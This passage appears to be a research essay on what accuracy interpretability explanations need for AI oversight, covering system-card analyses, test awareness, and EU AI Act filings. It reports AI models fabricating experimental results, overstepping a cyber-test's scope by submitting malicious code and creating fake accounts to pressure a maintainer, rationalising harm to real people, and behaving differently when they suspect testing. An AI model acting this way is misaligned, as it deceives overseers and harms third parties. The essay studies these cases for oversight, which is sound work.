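A study that catches fewer than about half of the faults can't help the overseer decide in this case, because she would withhold the model whatever the study found. Raising the share of faults caught from 40% to 60% would therefore help her, but raising it from 10% to 40% would not, even though it would be a scientific advance.

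The theorem uses the overseer's own probabilities to value evidence, so an explanation with an exaggerated score can be worse than no explanation. If she believes that the study catches 90% of faults but it really catches 40%, she will release the model whenever the study finds nothing. Her true expected loss is 12 units, more than if she had never commissioned the study.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar standard to research. They want the field to judge its work by the decisions it informs, and they count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise. But they also defend exploratory work that doesn't recommend any action, such as the study of the Mary-and-John circuit, which later research on circuits built on.

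David Miller raises the related objection that the theorem can't explain why scientists collect evidence when they don't expect it to affect any decision. The encyclopedia's example is the search for the Higgs boson, which cost billions of dollars and was worthwhile mainly for what physicists learned. Research on neural networks may also be valuable for its own sake, or for decisions that nobody can foresee yet.

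### Good enough for the task, or nearly complete?

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue the pragmatic goal of explanations that are good enough for a particular task or the ambitious goal of understanding networks almost completely.

The pragmatists' best argument is that testing an explanation on a task shows whether it is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the DeepMind team's prediction that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly wrong, and the team learned more from such tests than from improving its reconstruction scores. The paper also points out that researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested while understanding very little about how that recognition worked. They used a direction in the model's activations that came from a single pair of contrasting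 prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The team acknowledges that a task can be a poor stand-in for the real goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could do well on a benchmark but miss every careful deception.

Leo Gao makes the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His best argument is that if we don't know why a safety method works, we can't tell when it will stop working. Future systems may be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, whereas testing a program's outputs gives only a few clues at a time.

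Gao also argues that ambitious research does provide feedback. When he wrote, every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests researchers could devise, which left plenty of room to measure progress. His team had found circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels by training models with sparse connections. The Mary-and-John circuit, which handles a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads with 64 channels each. But the team found its small circuits in models it had built to be easy to understand, not in models already in use.

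A 2023 proposal in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes much of Anthropic's interpretability research, suggests that researchers might break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about small circuits and then settle those mathematically. This is difficult because, as one reply to Gao shows, to answer even one question about a model with certainty, we have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change the answer. Backup heads and heads that push against the right answer make this hard in practice as well as in theory.

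Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep track of will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can keep track of perhaps a paragraph. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than individual molecules. Their argument is strong against explanations that a person has to hold in mind, but weaker against long explanations that software can check. So far, though, researchers have produced those long explanations only for small networks or limited parts of larger ones.

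Much of this dispute is about which decision the explanation is for. The pragmatists are right that success on a task is enough for choosing where to investigate, and often for confirming faults and editing models, because people can check the results of those decisions. People usually can't check a decision to rule out a dangerous mechanism, so Gao is right that it needs something stronger. That doesn't mean overseers should wait for complete understanding. Barez and colleagues argue that waiting would delay useful systems and that partial understanding with good safeguards may be enough for ordinary uses, but they make an exception for high-stakes ones.

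An overseer who can't get a better explanation may still be able to reduce the damage a failure would do. If she limits the model's access so that a failure does 100 units of damage instead of 10,000, she can release the model with a failure rate of up to 10%. About 30 tests without a failure would then be enough, provided the access limits hold.

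## What do present uses of interpretability in oversight show about the accuracy needed?

Anthropic now examines its models' activations as part of its safety assessments and publishes the findings in system cards, documents about a new model's abilities and risks. The cards show how one developer uses partial explanations when it has to make a judgement. The European Union will soon require documentation of how certain AI systems work, and a study from August 2026 tested whether circuits could supply part of it.

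### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) describes a search for places where the model's activations didn't match what it wrote. A Claude model investigated transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activation at one token into an English description. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

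In one transcript, the model wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The model hadn't run any code, because the session had no tools for it. The NLA described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

The transcript alone shows that the report was false. According to the NLA, the model also represented the runs as invented. This matters for choosing a remedy because careless mistakes and deliberate inventions may need different training. If the NLA is wrong, engineers might choose the wrong remedy, but they will still know that the report was false.

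Another example is harder to check. In a simulated conversation covering many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it, while repeatedly pointing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but at several points the NLA described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a test. This partly supports the NLA's descriptions, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were right.

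*White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one method of reading activations can produce made-up content. Anthropic therefore looks for concepts that come up consistently at different positions in the text and treats them as solid evidence. This protects against random errors but not against errors the method makes every time.

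Anthropic lists ten patterns in the newer card, such as leaving out a caveat that the model represented as important, and concludes that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. It gives neither an error rate for the NLA's descriptions nor a minimum accuracy that they had to meet. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so the conclusion assumes that the released version works in much the same way.

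These weaknesses matter less because Anthropic had plenty of other evidence. It ran about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour, monitored its use inside the company and reviewed its training data. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", it cited what models did in a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not anything found in their activations.

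### How often does a model suspect a test?

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic therefore estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview had this suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same online summary, reports that the activations showed signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged this rate low enough to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior".

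"Low enough" implies a limit, but the summary doesn't give one. The 29% is also hard to interpret without the method's error rates:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose, with invented error rates, that the method detects 80% of the transcripts in which the model suspects a test and raises a false alarm on 25% of the others. A measured share of 29% then means a true share of about 7%. If the method instead detects 40% and raises false alarms on 5%, the true share is about 69%. The same measurement could therefore be reassuring or cast doubt on most of the test results, depending on the method's error rates.

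The ambiguous cases also leave a lot of room for error. The method found unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%, so counting the ambiguous turns would more than double the rate.

An intervention can provide better evidence. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers could run this experiment with only a crude idea of how the model recognises a test. But suppressing one representation can disturb other computations, so the result is convincing only if suppressing an unrelated representation has a smaller effect.

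A rough estimate is enough when people can check the consequences directly. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that in coding tasks where the model was likely to exploit the grading, about 24% of training episodes carried hidden signs that it expected a grader. This affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself. Engineers can inspect the code, so it makes little difference to them whether the true figure is 15% or 35%.

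### An attack on real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, could break into a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

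The model often explained such attacks in its reasoning by concluding that the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this explanation by replaying the test in simulation and asking the model what was in scope. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for its conclusion and frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated reason is therefore at best an incomplete explanation of the attacks.

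Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real. An evaluator can follow this advice without knowing anything about the mechanism.

Someone who wants to retrain the model needs to know more. If the model attacks because it represents its targets as simulated, training it to judge its surroundings better might help. If it would attack anyway and its conclusion that they are simulated is a rationalisation, the same training could leave the behaviour in place. An explanation would have to be right about the causal path from that representation to the attack, but it could be wrong about most of the rest of the network.

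Anthropic had already reported in its June card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This finding is relevant to motive, but it is too general to predict what the model would do in a particular test.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

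The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must write technical documentation that authorities can use to check whether the system complies (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs.

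Annex IV also requires providers to report how accurate the *system* is, including for particular groups of people, and to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. It doesn't require them to report how accurate their account of the system's logic is. That account is part of the design specifications, so a provider could probably comply by describing the algorithms, what they optimise for and the main design choices, without identifying any circuits.

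According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This right applies in most of the high-risk areas that the Act lists, if the deployer used the system's output to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

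BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation could meet this standard by correctly identifying which facts about the person determined the outcome. A deployer can test that by changing those facts and running the system again, without looking inside it. But the explanation must also include any fact that would have led to a refusal by itself, and the lender's notice left one out.

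Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

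Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026, so it seems to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, and it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Thousands of analyses of one model

A provider might still want to use a circuit to document how a system works. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

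The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the metric for evaluating circuits and the sample of prompts. Every setting came from published work. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings, which Mahale calls specifications. Every run with one search objective crashed, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold and 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

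All nine possible statements occurred. The most common was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse" with 28.5%. The chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements is

1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1)) ≈ 73.2%

where *n* is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement and *N* is 7,561. With nine statements, this chance can't be higher than about 89%.

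This figure treats statements that differ in one respect as no closer than statements that differ in both. A truthlikeness measure would give partial credit for agreement in one respect. We can calculate from Mahale's counts that two random statements disagree about the layers 57% of the time, about the size 60% of the time, and about both 44% of the time. With partial credit, the average disagreement is still about 59%.

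Standardising the analysis helps less than we might expect:

| Statements compared | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| All statements | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

Fixing any one of the other choices lowered the overall figure by at most about three percentage points. The last two rows show that the circuits agree with one another more than random circuits of the same size do, so the circuits contain information.

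I think the 73.2% overstates how often competent analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits have only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the answers right, barely better than guessing. An analyst would be unlikely to file one of those. One of the four evaluation metrics also accounted for 52% of the statements, because it rejected only 13 of its 3,960 circuits.

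Mahale says the two most common statements contradict each other, but they may describe different parts of one mechanism. A tiny circuit could contain just the final copying step in the late layers, while a huge one could include many connections in the early layers. But someone who read both statements in official filings would reasonably think at least one was wrong.

The problem remains despite these objections. Even among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers, which exceeds the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The disagreement also isn't confined to tiny circuits, since those with 2,000 connections disagreed 57% of the time.

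Unlike the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, these circuits also don't seem to be different descriptions of the same computation. The median pair shared 4% of its combined connections. Two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right about as often as chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a second study on the model Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Larger models have more components, and Mahale doesn't predict whether that would increase or reduce the disagreement.

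### When should a provider be allowed to file a circuit?

Mahale proposes a criterion for filing. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider can file the statement only if

share of specifications that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. The study considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so the share would have to be at least 80%. The actual share was 41.1%. Mahale also tried simpler statements for people affected by a decision. The simplest had only two versions, and the more common one reached 72.9%.

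This criterion is practical because regulators don't have to decide which settings are correct. If the nine statements exclude one another, at most one is true, so at least 58.9% of the specifications produced a false statement.

However, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because every analyst could make the same mistake. A statement can also pass by being vague, as "Some of the model's layers produce the answer" would with a share of 100%.

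In a less obvious example from Mahale's data, all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of those sizes. A provider who listed only large circuits as defensible would pass at any tolerance and reveal nothing about the model.

A regulator could prevent this by also requiring that random circuits of the same size usually lead to a different statement. It would also need to check the provider's list of settings, since a narrow list makes agreement easier. Article 11 allows the Commission to amend Annex IV in light of technical progress (Future of Life Institute text), so it may be able to add such requirements without a new law.

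### Finding problems and ruling them out

The accuracy that Mahale measured would be a serious problem for a filing, but much less of one for choosing what to investigate. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts for review when the activity of a feature for a concept such as deception or distress was in the top 1% (*Section 4b* of the online summary). A feature that researchers had labelled as guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

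The 99th percentile is a precise cutoff, but it only sets how much people have to read. A search through a harmless model would also have a top 1%. The labels don't have to be very accurate, because reviewers can read the transcripts and judge them, and they lose only some time if half of the flagged transcripts are innocent.

An assessment that finds nothing needs to be much more accurate. Before making Claude Mythos Preview available in tools that let it act inside the company, Anthropic tested its alignment for 24 hours. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 assessments in parallel. *Section 4a* of the summary reports that they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later.

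Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It bases this claim on an alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question. The alignment assessment by itself supports only "unlikely".

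An overseer can't compare "very unlikely" with a limit such as 0.1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk judgements and then goes by feel, although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Going by feel may be acceptable while several kinds of evidence agree, but it would be hard to defend if a release depended only on evidence from the model's internals.

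If "unlikely" means 10%, an overseer who wants to lower that to 0.1% by examining the model's internals must search them almost completely, as with the suspected deception circuit. The overseer would also have to recognise kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen before. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.
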